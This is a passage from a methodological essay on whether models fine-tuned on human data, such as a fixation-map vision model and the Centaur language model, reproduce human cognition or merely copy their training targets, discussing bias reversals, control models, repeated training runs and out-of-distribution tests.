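4. Estimate how much imperfect copying could vary. Rubinov recommends generating many artificial datasets that match the existing explanation and are otherwise random, then checking whether the real result stands out from them. For fixation maps, one could blur the human maps and add noise until they are as far from the originals as the model's maps are expected to be, and measure the bias in each version. This range can be updated once the trained model's actual fit is known.
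5. Write down a result that human-like processing makes clearly more probable than copying does. If there isn't one for this statistic, use a different statistic to argue for human-like processing.
6. Keep separate images for training, for deciding when to stop and for the final test.

Knights's published figures are enough for a rough version of the third step. For object size, animacy and entropy, tuning moved the base model part of the way toward the human results, which is the direction we would expect from copying.

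The last step matters for Knights's study because the source of the stopping images is unclear. Knights checked the loss on them every 200 training steps, stopped after three checks without enough improvement, and kept the version with the lowest loss. With eight images per step and a limit of 20 passes through the data, Knights could have had up to about 125 versions to choose from. Knights selected the model partly on its test images if the stopping images were among the 5,000 used for the results, but not if they came from the 10,000 training images.

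Any distortion is probably small, because the choice of when to stop training was among successive versions of one model and depended on overall loss rather than object size. Setting aside some of the training images for that choice would remove the doubt with little extra work. The maps the model learned from would still contain the small-object bias.

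## Weigh a reversal in the direction of a bias

Knights relies most on the reversal of the object-size bias, from −0.007 in the base model to +0.009 in the tuned one. The reversal is better evidence than an increase in a bias the base model already had, but it counts against only one rival explanation.

### What a change of sign rules out

If the training had only sharpened the attention that the model already had, every existing preference would have grown by the same factor. The animacy preference could have grown this way, since it went from +0.021 to +0.029, an increase by a factor of about 1.4. But the preference for large objects reversed, going from −0.007 to +0.009. Multiplying by a positive factor can't change the sign, so the new direction must have come from the training.

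The same argument would be useful for language models. If a base model reliably shows the opposite of the human pattern and its fine-tuned version reliably shows the human pattern, fine-tuning did more than strengthen an existing tendency.

The reversal also seems real for the images that Knights tested, although the reported comparison between models covers only the density on small objects. A direct test would be to calculate the change in the bias for each image and check whether the average change differs from zero.

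The published t-values make it fairly clear that the change in bias is larger than noise alone would explain. A t-value is an average divided by its standard error, so the standard errors are about 0.0020 for the base model's bias and 0.0023 for the tuned model's. The standard error of the change is at most their sum, 0.0043, and the change of 0.016 is more than three times that.

So amplification alone cannot explain the result, but absorption still can. A model that copies the human maps would pick up people's preference for small objects from them, even if the base model didn't have that bias.

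### A weighted average can change sign

On the simplest version of copying, which can be called the mixture account, the trained model's output is a weighted average of the base model's output and the human targets. If B is the base model's map, P the human map and w the weight on the human map, then at each location i

M(i) = (1 − w) · B(i) + w · P(i)

The density on an object is a sum over the map divided by a fixed area, so densities mix in the same proportions, and so do differences between densities. If the base model's bias is b and the human bias is h, the trained model's bias is

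(1 − w)b + wh

When b is negative and h is positive, the bias is zero if (1 − w)|b| = wh, which gives w = |b| / (|b| + h). Any larger w makes the bias positive.

For object size, b is −0.007 and h is +0.030, so the sign changes once w exceeds 0.007/0.037, or about 0.19. The tuned model's bias of +0.009 corresponds to a weight of 0.016/0.037, or about 0.43. Knights doesn't report these weights, which are approximate because they come from rounded averages. They still show that a model could reverse its bias by moving less than a fifth of the way towards the human maps.

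On this account, zero is a point on the line between the base model's bias and people's, and how easily a model crosses it depends on where the model started. If the base model's bias had been −0.030, crossing zero would have taken a weight above 0.5, and a weight of 0.43 would have left the bias at about −0.004. The actual base model started so close to zero that even the shuffled control, which learned from maps of the wrong images, reached −0.0004 with a weight of about 0.18.

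Comparing the two biases does reveal a problem for the mixture account. The animacy preference was 0.021 in the base model, 0.029 in the tuned model and 0.077 in people, which implies a weight of only 0.008/0.056, or about 0.14. One can do the same calculation for the densities from which Knights derived the biases.

| Measure | Implied weight on the human maps | Range that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|
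| Object-size bias | 0.43 | 0.41 to 0.46 |
| Animacy preference | 0.14 | 0.13 to 0.16 |
| Density on small objects | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.45 |
| Density on large objects | 0.29 | 0.14 to 0.43 |
| Density on living things | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| Density on other objects | 0.43 | 0.29 to 0.57 |

A single weight of about 0.3 would fit all four densities, which Knights gives to only two decimal places. But it would produce an object-size bias of about +0.004 and an animacy preference of about +0.038, whereas the observed values are +0.009 and +0.029. Rounding cannot explain these gaps. Sampling may contribute, because the two biases come from overlapping but different sets of images. Still, the figures are evidence against a model that mixes in the human maps by the same amount everywhere.

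They do not count against uneven copying, because some parts of the human pattern are probably easier to learn than others. For example, a network could reduce the loss by learning that people look at objects more than at the background, without learning which objects are alive. This is consistent with the tuned model's densities, which rose by about 0.03 on both living things and other objects, leaving the animacy preference unchanged.

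Uneven copying is a very flexible explanation, however. If the weight could be anything from 0 to 1 on small objects and, separately, on large ones, the object-size bias could fall anywhere between −0.08 and +0.10, so fitting +0.009 is only weak evidence for uneven copying. A proper test would require estimating beforehand which parts of the maps this network learns most easily, perhaps by training it on artificial maps with known biases. The flexibility is also a problem for Knights, whose argument depends on copying making a reversal unlikely.

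Knights takes the reversal as a sign of representational change. Copying also requires some change inside the model, but a new human-like effect can appear with almost all of the model unchanged. In *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, Binz and Schulz (2023) froze the weights of the language model LLaMA and trained a single linear layer to predict human choices from its final-layer activations. They called the result CENTaUR, which is a different model from the later and larger Centaur.

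One of the datasets came from the horizon task, in which people choose repeatedly between two options and learn about the rewards as they go. When people have more choices ahead of them, they pick the option they know less about more often. LLaMA showed this human tendency only with the extra layer, even though the rest of the model encoded the task exactly as before.

### Why a correct direction is weak evidence

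In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), the psychologist Paul Meehl described a general problem with predictions that specify only a direction. He observed that two groups of people are almost never exactly equal on anything, so a large and precise enough study will nearly always find some difference. In data from more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, 91% of the pairings among 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, had a statistically significant relationship.

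Meehl then imagines drawing theories from one urn and experiments from another, and pairing them at random, so that the theories have no connection with the experiments. If each theory predicts which of two groups will score higher, half the predictions will still come true. As experiments become more precise, the chance of confirming a worthless theory therefore approaches one half. Meehl compares this to a theory of the weather that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April. In physics, by contrast, a theory usually predicts a number, so more precise measurement makes the test harder to pass.

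Lykken (1968) concludes in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research* that confirming a single directional prediction should usually add little to one's confidence in a theory, and recommends testing most theories with several predictions.

Knights's analysis is precise in Meehl's sense. With 3,068 images, a bias of 0.009 is about four standard errors from zero, even though it is only about 3% of the density on either kind of object. Almost any training that changes attention will move the object-size bias a little, and a sample of this size can detect small movements. Meehl's urns also understate the problem, because a worthless theory there gets the direction right only half the time. Copying should get it right much more often, since it moves the model towards people. Copying and human-like processing therefore both predict the reversal, so the reversal isn't evidence against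 copying.

Suppose a positive object-size bias has a probability of 0.95 under human-like processing and 0.80 under copying. If the odds were 4 to 1 against human-like processing, finding the bias would only change them to about 3.4 to 1.

Now suppose that human-like processing would put the bias between 0.02 and 0.04 with a probability of 0.7, while copying that fits as loosely as Knights's model does would put it there with a probability of 0.1. A result in that range would be 7 times as likely under human-like processing as under copying, and would change the same starting odds to 7 to 4 in favour of human-like processing. A result outside the range, such as Knights's +0.009, would be a third as likely under human-like processing as under copying, and would change the odds to 12 to 1 against.

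Knights could fairly object that nobody claimed the tuned model was fully human-like, only that it had become more so. That weaker claim is more likely to be true, but this measurement supports it less, because any value between the base model's and people's would fit both the claim and copying.

### Reversals that copying would not produce

A reversal would be much better evidence if the human targets did not contain the bias. Someone could shift attention from small objects to the background in Knights's 10,000 training maps until the average object-size bias was zero. The human value h in the mixture formula would then be 0, and the trained model's bias would be (1 − w)b. Since b is −0.007, this could never be positive, and at a weight of 0.43 it would be −0.004.

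If the model still came to favour small objects, it would have reconstructed the preference from something else in the maps. It might have learned a general rule, such as looking where there is most to find out, which could also be why people look at small objects. Or it might have used a more superficial clue. If many small objects in the photographs are things people hold, a model that had learned to attend to hands would attend to those objects too. The experiment would therefore need to check whether the effect survived without such clues. A less artificial version would leave the maps unchanged and train only on images in which people happened to favour large objects. Copying should then strengthen the base model's preference for large objects.

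Another kind of test uses a bias that reverses direction in people, as one does in risky choice. Suppose someone can choose between £5 for certain and a 5% chance of £100, which are both worth £5 on average. People who read a description of such a gamble tend to choose as if the rare prize were more likely than it is, while people who have to learn about the gamble by trying it repeatedly tend to choose as if the prize were less likely than it is. Psychologists call this contrast the description–experience gap. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) calls the underweighting of rare events one of the most robust findings about decisions from experience.

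A researcher could train a language model on one side of this gap and test it on the other:

1. Measure the base model on both described and experienced gambles. If it already shows the human reversal, the experiment cannot show that fine-tuning produced it. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) provides a model for this step. It covers 20 language models, with each prospect presented either as a description or as a history of outcomes, and compares their choices with those of people and of a rule that always maximises the expected payoff.
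2. Fine-tune the model only on choices that people made from descriptions, where they overweight rare events.
3. Test it on gambles that it knows only from a list of past outcomes. Each list should contain the rare outcome as often as its probability implies, such as once in 20 draws for a 5% chance. In ten random draws, a 5% prize fails to appear about 60% of the time, and a model that had never seen the £100 would avoid the gamble for that reason alone.
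4. Give people the same lists, and check that they underweight the rare outcomes.
5. Repeat the experiment the other way round, training on experience and testing on description.

If the model had only learned to favour rare prizes, it would favour them in the lists too, which is the wrong direction. If it had learned nothing that applied to lists, it would behave like the base model. Copying would not teach it to shift in the right direction, so a reversal that matched people's would be unlikely under absorption.

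Other explanations would remain. For example, a model that handles long lists poorly might overlook the single £100 and appear to underweight it. The timing of people's choices could help to test this explanation. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* reports that people who have just experienced a rare event behave as if they become less sensitive to it. Their apparent sensitivity is lowest about three trials after the event, peaks at about 12 to 15 trials, and then fades again. A model that only overlooks items would not be expected to produce this pattern, and it could not copy the pattern from described gambles, which contain no sequence of trials. Predicting this pattern is also much closer to the numerical predictions that Meehl admired in physics than predicting only a direction.

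Binz and Schulz ran a related experiment, but they trained on both decisions from description and decisions from experience. They fitted one layer to choices from more than 13,000 described gambles and from the horizon task. They then tested it on a task that was in neither dataset, in which one option came with a description and the other with a list of outcomes. People in that task rely too heavily on the described option. Without this training, LLaMA gave both options equal weight, whereas the fine-tuned model mostly followed the described one, as people do.

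It also predicted individual choices better. Its negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better predictions, was 4,521, compared with 6,308 for LLaMA and 5,978 for random guessing.

This is better evidence than a bias the model could have copied directly from its training targets, because neither dataset asked people to weigh a described option against an experienced one. Copying could still have contributed. The training data included over a million human choices about described gambles and 67,200 from the horizon task, so a layer fitted to both may have learned to rely mainly on descriptions. Training on experienced gambles alone would remove this problem, unlike training on described gambles alone.

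### From texture to shape

The best-known reversal in computer vision comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape 95.9% of the time, but the convolutional network ResNet-50 did so only 22% of the time. The network's only human-derived training targets were ordinary object labels, so copying people's responses to the test cannot explain the reversal.

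Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on photographs redone in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so texture no longer helped identify the object. Its shape score rose to 81%. Knights cites this work as earlier evidence that training can move a network towards human-like processing.

Like the object-size bias, the score combines two quantities and doesn't show either one separately. It is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. A hypothetical network that names the shape in 20% of the images and the texture in 70% scores 22%. If training cuts the texture answers to 5% and leaves the shape answers at 20%, the score rises to 80%. A network could therefore reverse its preference as much as ResNet-50 did without recognising any more shapes.

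Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, make the same criticism and recommend measuring sensitivity to shape and to texture separately. They also found that convolutional networks recognise little in the original test images. When the networks could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%.

Researchers also disagree about how strongly such networks rely on texture. Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the original test pushed networks towards texture, because texture filled most of the image, and pushed people towards shape, because they answered by choosing among icons. When they removed one kind of information at a time, the networks' accuracy fell more when shape was disrupted. But disrupting shape may have done more damage to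 the images. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, compared blurred and distorted images that had lost similar amounts of information about the object's category. All five convolutional networks they tested did worse without texture than without shape. Their measure of lost information depends on a set of hand-designed image features, so the disagreement may continue.

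A more direct test of whether a high shape score comes with human-like shape perception is a task that can't be solved just by ignoring texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, which requires it to use the arrangement of the pieces.

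Training on restyled photographs greatly increased the networks' preference for shape over texture but had little or no effect on their anagram scores. The same was true of two other methods that increase the preference. Across 86 models, shape preference and anagram score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. The best models came close to human performance on the anagrams, so the low scores of the networks trained on restyled photographs were not due to the task being impossible.

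*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on images in which parts of a scene together form a hidden shape. A standard ResNet-50 identified 9% of the hidden shapes, and one trained on restyled photographs identified 14%. Lu and colleagues also trained networks on images that began blurred and low in contrast and colour, then gradually improved as a child's vision does. Of these networks, the one with the strongest preference for shape identified 36%. Its preference for shape in the original test was also close to people's, so two networks can both show a strong reversal there and still differ greatly in how well they recognise shapes.

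A model can also become more human-like in this bias and less human-like in other ways. In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) studied networks trained on images with small alterations designed to fool them. This training raised the share of conflicting images that ResNet-50 classified by shape from 17% to about 44%, compared with 78% for people. But the network's accuracy on low-contrast images fell from 84% to about 32%, while people scored 66%. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is not enough to make a network reason as people do.

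The score can even rise without any training. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test images before showing them to a model with fixed weights. The model already preferred shape, with a score of 0.60, so this was not a reversal, but the score kept rising as they added more blur. A moderate amount of blur also raised the agreement between the model's mistakes and people's from 0.28 to 0.37, where 0 is chance. They point out that the best filters resemble the filtering that human vision applies to briefly shown images. The model may therefore be more human-like in a meaningful way when its input is blurred, but the added similarity comes from what reaches the network, since the network itself is the same.

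A test of Knights's model comparable to the anagrams would measure what the model does with small objects, by covering them up and checking whether the summary vector changes more than it does in the base model. Because the training penalised changes to that vector, the attention maps may have shifted towards small objects without much change in the information the model takes from them.

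## Choose comparison models that isolate the human signal

Knights's tuned model differs from the base model in several ways. It had extra training, and its training maps had general features such as a bias towards the middle of the picture. Each map was also paired with the right image, and the maps contained a preference for small objects. Any of these could have shifted the object-size bias. A good comparison model lacks only one of them, so that researchers can attribute a difference between it and the tuned model to the missing one.

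### The base model and fine-tuning on other data

A difference between the tuned model and its base model shows that fine-tuning had an effect, but not which part of it was responsible.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen language models on Psych-101, the same data used to train Centaur, which contains 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments written out as text. They compared eight of the models with their base models on participants whose choices were not in the training data. Fine-tuning lowered the negative log-likelihood by 0.188 on average, and by at least 0.138 in every case. For the smallest of the eight, it fell from 0.731 to 0.528, which is roughly like raising the probability given to each actual choice from 48% to 59%. Size mattered much less, since after fine-tuning a model with 14 billion parameters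 was only 0.019 better than one from the same family with 0.6 billion.

Some of this gain may have little to do with how people choose. A base model may give probability to words that are not among the allowed answers, or may be confidently wrong. With two allowed answers, a model given only those answers and guessing evenly between them would score 0.69. In an experiment where people chose between described gambles, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 1.01 before fine-tuning and 0.60 after. Guessing evenly would have achieved 0.32 of that 0.41 improvement. But in an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three objects, guessing evenly would score 1.10, and the model went from 1.13 to 0.79. Almost all of that improvement required information about people's answers. The score for guessing evenly is therefore worth reporting alongside the base model's.

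Fine-tuning on unrelated data tests whether any further training would have helped. Oh and Gobet used models that other developers had fine-tuned for general instruction-following or reasoning, including Hermes and Nemotron. None predicted human choices better than its base model. Among models with about eight billion parameters, the average score (lower is better) was 0.92 for the base model, 0.98 for Hermes, 1.43 for Nemotron and 0.64 for the model trained on Psych-101.

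Oh and Gobet also tested two models trained on other records of human behaviour. Be.FM, trained on data including economic games and personality data, averaged 0.99, although they report modest gains on tasks close to its training. The eight-billion-parameter version of Socrates, trained on answers from 210 social science experiments, averaged 15.07. Oh and Gobet explain that Socrates learned how groups of people respond, whereas Psych-101 requires following one person's choices from trial to trial. That may be part of the reason, but a score of 15 means that Socrates typically gave the actual choice a probability of less than one in a million. Random guessing would do far better on most of these tasks, so Socrates was probably also answering in the wrong format.

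Oh and Gobet conclude that the improvement is specific to the human choices in Psych-101. Their results are good evidence that general fine-tuning doesn't produce the improvement, but weaker evidence that it comes from what people chose, because the comparison models had been trained on neither the choices nor the format of these transcripts.

The comparison models also differed in their training methods, the amount of data and sometimes the version of the base model, which can affect the results. Oh and Gobet trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model with a large adapter scored 0.513, slightly better than the 0.516 of their 14-billion-parameter model with a small one. A control should therefore use the same base model, adapter size and amount of data as the model it is compared with.

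### Shuffled human targets

Shuffling people's choices addresses the problem of format. For Psych-101, one could replace the choice on each trial with one from a different trial of the same experiment that used the same option labels. A control model trained on this data would learn which answers are allowed and how often people pick each one, but could not learn how choices depend on what people saw.

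Knights did the equivalent with fixation maps. The proportion of the tuned model's shift that also appears in the control is

(control − base) / (tuned − base)

The control accounts for about 41% of the change in the object-size bias, since (−0.0004 + 0.007) / (0.009 + 0.007) = 0.0066/0.016 ≈ 0.41. It accounts for 50% of the change in the animacy preference (0.004/0.008) and about 28% of the change in entropy. Knights's figures are rounded, so the true proportions could be from 38% to 45% for object size and from 38% to 63% for animacy.

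Knights describes the control's shifts as marginal, but the tuned model's shifts are also small compared with the human biases. A substantial part of the change Knights reports did not require the maps to match the images.

A model can learn something from mismatched maps because they are still maps of where people look. Suppose that for any image, the model is equally likely to be trained on any of N human maps, P₁ to P_N. Its expected loss for producing the map M is

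(1/N) Σⱼ D(Pⱼ‖M)

If P̄ is the average of the N maps, this equals D(P̄‖M) plus a term that doesn't depend on M. The loss is therefore lowest when M equals P̄. If two maps are equally common, one with 80% of attention on the left and the other with 80% on the right, the model minimizes its loss by putting 50% on each side every time.

The average of thousands of fixation maps is concentrated towards the centre, so the shuffled control should learn to attend there. Knights's figures fit this explanation. The control's attention became slightly more concentrated, and its density rose on both small and large objects, as expected if attention moved away from the edges and the objects in these photographs tend to be near the middle. That shift could change the object-size bias simply because of where small and large objects are in the photographs.

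### The average human target

Training a model with the average human map as the target for every image would test this explanation. In theory, this model and the shuffled control have the same best solution, but the shuffled control's conflicting targets make its training noisier, and it could memorise some of the arbitrary pairings. If both models shifted by the same amount, general viewing habits would be enough to explain the shuffled control's shift. If the shuffled control shifted further, noise or memorisation would be a likely reason.

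An even easier check, which needs no training, is to lay the average training map over every test image and calculate the map's object-size bias and animacy preference. Since the map is the same for every image, any bias comes entirely from where objects are in the photographs.

For choices, the average target is the overall rate at which people pick each option. A model trained on it would learn, for example, that people choose the safe option 60% of the time, but not when they choose it.

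### Copying that depends on the image

The other 59% of the shift in object-size bias and the other 50% of the shift in animacy preference did depend on matching maps to images. Knights attributes the tuned model's advantage over the control to the "structured, semantic content" of the fixation signal. The control supports calling the signal structured, but the evidence doesn't show that it is semantic.

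Suppose people often move their cursors to sharp edges. A network trained on the correct maps could learn to attend to them, which might improve its performance on small objects because they have a lot of edge for their area. The shuffled control could not learn this because its maps have no consistent relation to the edges in its images. The tuned model would therefore beat the control, even though it had only learned a visual shortcut for reproducing human maps.

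Shuffling rules out copying that ignores the image but not copying that depends on it, because image-dependent copying and human-like processing both require the right map for each image.

Knights could narrow the possibilities by swapping maps only between similar scenes, such as two kitchens. The control could then learn that people look at the worktop in kitchens, so any remaining advantage for the tuned model would have to come from finer details. But even swapping maps between nearly identical photographs would not show how the model used those details.

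### Non-human targets and targets without the effect

To test whether the human origin of the targets matters, researchers can replace them with equally detailed targets from another source. For fixation maps, a simple program could mark high-contrast areas and blur the marks to look like human maps. If a model trained on these maps also came to favour small objects, the bias would not depend on anything specific to people.

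The digit study by Pavlovic and colleagues makes this kind of comparison between machine-made and human labels for its artificial digits. Both kinds of label spread probability across the possible digits, so they are equally detailed in form.

However, the human and machine-made labels often disagree about the most likely digit, so the comparison changes the main answer as well as the uncertainty around it. The machine-made labels may also be easier for a network to learn, because another network produced them. A stricter control would keep people's most common choice and its share of the probability, and use the other model only to divide the rest among the remaining digits. Any difference in results would then come from which alternatives people had in mind.

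Pavlovic and colleagues have a better control for their ordinary handwritten digits. Earlier work had found that networks trained on human label distributions were more accurate. But collecting several human judgements can also correct wrong labels, so the improvement might have come from better labels instead of from the information about uncertainty. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore trained another set of networks on only the majority label from the same judgements, which keeps any corrections but removes the disagreement between people.

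They report accuracy on the original labels for images that people disagreed about:

| Network | Majority label only | Full human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Two hidden layers | 56.4% | 60.2% |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 69.8% | 73.7% |

The full distribution helped in all three designs, so correcting labels cannot fully explain the improvement. Pavlovic and colleagues consider the accuracy gains less important than two other benefits. The models' probabilities matched human uncertainty better on difficult images, and results were more consistent across training runs.

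This control shows that the disagreement in the labels contributed to the result, but not how the network used it. For Knights, the corresponding control would be a model trained on maps without an average object-size bias.

### Separating pretraining from fine-tuning

These comparisons mostly change the fine-tuning targets while keeping the base model the same. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) changed both. They fine-tuned two pretrained language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of instructions with example answers, Flan and Tulu-2. They did three training runs for each combination and measured 32 cognitive biases.

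The test for each bias compares a model's answers to a neutral question and to one with a biasing element. In the anchoring test, for instance, the model is asked how much it would allocate to some purpose, either directly or after being asked whether it would allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and positive values indicate the expected bias.

Itzhak and colleagues then treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same pretraining were on average about 11% closer to each other than to models with different pretraining. For models with the same instruction data, the difference was only about 4%. The silhouette score, which measures how clearly items fall into groups and has a maximum of 1, was 0.104 for grouping by pretraining, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups.

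So pretraining mattered more than the instruction data, although 0.104 is a low score and the groups overlapped considerably. An analysis of scores from individual scenarios also found a small but statistically significant effect of the instruction data. The main pattern reappeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned.

The study also shows how a comparison with the base model alone can mislead. One test measured whether a model was more willing to accept a valid argument when its conclusion was believable. Between the base models and the developers' own fine-tuned versions, OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. Fine-tuning brought the bias out, but its direction depended mainly on the starting model. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction datasets, most models based on T5 still had positive scores, and most based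 on OLMo still had negative ones. Someone who compared only T5 before and after fine-tuning could have wrongly concluded that its instruction data had taught it the bias.

This result may not apply to models like Centaur, for two reasons. First, OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the effect of "pretraining" includes those differences. Second, the models were fine-tuned on instructions with answers rather than choices recorded in experiments. Training a model directly to predict biased choices could have a much stronger influence. A direct test would be to fine-tune two different base models on the same human choices and on shuffled versions of them.

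### Human patterns without human targets

If a model shows a human-like pattern without ever having learned from human-derived targets, it could not have copied the pattern from them. Other models may also be able to develop the pattern without copying it.

A base language model doesn't meet this condition, even if it has never seen data from a psychology experiment. In one experiment in Psych-101, people compared options on several attributes. The 14-billion-parameter base model, which wasn't fine-tuned on any of the choices, scored 0.19 (lower is better), the same as a cognitive model designed for the task. Random guessing would score 0.69.

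But the model's pretraining data presumably includes people's explanations of their decisions, and it may include descriptions of the experiments themselves. The test prompts also contained the same participant's earlier choices, so the model could have picked up that person's habits from the prompt. The result shows that fine-tuning on Psych-101 is not necessary for good predictions in this task, but not that the pattern arises independently of human data.

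The same problem is less obvious for vision models. Knights's base model had learned from labelled photographs, not fixation maps, yet it already had an animacy preference about a quarter as large as people's. So a model can develop some animacy preference without fixation maps. But people had chosen what to photograph, how to frame it and which objects to label, and all of these choices may reflect an interest in living things.

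A cleaner experiment would train a small network from random starting weights on material that contains no human answers. To study risky choice, for example, a researcher could train it only to multiply sums of money by probabilities, and would have to choose the sums and probabilities without using human choices as a guide. The network's own outputs would also have to show the human pattern, because adding even one layer fitted to human choices, as Binz and Schulz did with LLaMA, would bring human answers back into the training.

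A positive result could mean that the network handles probabilities as people do, but it could also mean that the task leads very different systems to make similar errors, much as Pylyshyn's box produced a pattern that came from English spelling. So this comparison can rule out copying without establishing human-like processing.

### Train every model more than once

Each of these comparisons assumes that the difference between two models comes from the ingredient that one of them lacks. But models trained on identical data can also differ because of example order and any random starting weights. The 41% and 50% for Knights's control come from single training runs, so they are uncertain.

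Knights's tuned model and control differ by 0.0094 in object-size bias. If that bias varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.005, the standard error of the difference with one run of each would be √2 × 0.005, or about 0.007, and the gap could easily be chance. With five runs of each, the standard error would fall to about 0.003, and the same gap would be fairly convincing. The real standard deviation might be much smaller than this illustrative value, but estimating it requires repeated runs. The shuffle should also change from run to run, because any single shuffle may happen to match some images with suitable maps.

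In the digit study, the full human distribution improved the accuracy of the network with one hidden layer by 0.9 percentage points over the majority label. Accuracy also varied by about 0.9 points from run to run, so a comparison of two single runs could easily have favored the majority label. Pavlovic and colleagues averaged over six runs, which makes the larger gains for the other two networks much more credible.

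Biases may be especially unstable. Itzhak and colleagues found that bias scores varied slightly more between runs than scores on a test of general knowledge, and some biases were near zero in one run and much larger in another. Their averages over three runs had correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 with the scores of the developers' original fine-tuned models, so the averages account for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in the original scores. Some of the mismatch may be due to differences in training, since Itzhak and colleagues used adapters and a smaller version of Flan.

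### The comparison models side by side

| Comparison model | What it holds fixed | What a difference from it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Architecture and earlier training | Fine-tuning had an effect | Which part of the fine-tuning mattered |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | Base model and, if matched, the amount and method of training | Further training alone does not produce the effect | Whether the model learned about people or only the format of the answers |
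| Shuffled human targets | The full set of human targets and their general features | The pairing of inputs and targets matters | Copying that depends on the input |
| Average human target for every input | The average human response | The effect needs more than general habits | Copying that depends on the input |
| Equally detailed non-human targets | The inputs and the form of the targets | Something specific to the human targets matters | Whether it is the human pattern, the accuracy of the targets or how easy they are to learn |
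| Human targets with the effect removed | Everything else in the human targets, as far as possible | The effect in the targets contributed to the effect in the model | How the model produces the effect, and whether other clues in the targets contribute |
| No human targets at all | The architecture and the task | Human targets add something that the task alone does not | If the pattern appears in both models, whether it comes from the task or from human-like processing |

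## Test the model where its training data did not reach

Comparison models help show which part of the training produced a human-like pattern, but not how far the pattern extends. Researchers can find out by testing a model on cases less and less like its training data. A model that only copies should do well on similar cases and get worse as they become less similar, while one that has learned the human process should keep matching people wherever they still use that process.

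| What is new in the test | What success supports | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The people | The model learned patterns that many people share | It memorised individuals, or people vary too much to predict |
| The wording | The pattern does not depend on particular words | The model tied its answers to details of the text |
| The structure of the task | The model can adapt what it learned to a changed problem | It learned answers for particular set-ups |
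| The domain | Training taught the model something general about people's answers | Training was too narrow, though the model may still be human-like in familiar tasks |
| Copying and the human process predict different answers | Copying the known pattern is an unlikely explanation | Copying is the better explanation, if people do give the other answer |

Each of these tests needs data from people in the new condition. If people lose a bias when the task changes and the model keeps it, the model fails the test, even though it still shows a pattern psychologists would recognise.

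Knights measured bias only on new photographs from the training collection, which puts those tests near the top of the table. Researchers have tested Centaur much more widely.

### How Centaur learned to predict choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They trained it on Psych-101, a dataset of transcripts they compiled from 60,092 participants. Each transcript gives the instructions and then one participant's whole session, trial by trial. Many of the experiments are "bandit" tasks, in which participants learn from repeated choices between options, as in the horizon task. Others test memory, planning or category learning.

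To build Centaur, Binz and colleagues froze Llama's weights and trained an adapter with only 0.15% as many parameters. They computed the loss only on the participants' choices in the transcripts. Training therefore rewarded Centaur for using the instructions only where they helped it predict what someone chose.

### New people

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of each experiment's participants and tested it on the other 10%. It predicted choices better than Llama in every experiment and better than specialised cognitive models in all but one. These cognitive models are theories of particular tasks with a few adjustable parameters, such as how quickly a person learns from rewards. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the cognitive models. These scores correspond to giving the actual choice a probability of roughly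 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively.

But the comparison with the cognitive models was uneven. Binz and colleagues fitted a single set of parameters to all the training participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts cognitive models at a disadvantage, because researchers usually fit them to each participant separately. Centaur could pick up each person's habits from the earlier choices in its prompt.

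Binz and colleagues also had Centaur predict each response without seeing the participant's earlier ones, using one dataset of risky choices and another of choices between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. Centaur then only matched the cognitive models, so its lead on these two datasets seems to have come from what the earlier responses revealed about each person. Using that information is legitimate for prediction, but it doesn't make Centaur a better account of how people weigh a gamble.

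### New stories, structures and domains

Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. Lower scores are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

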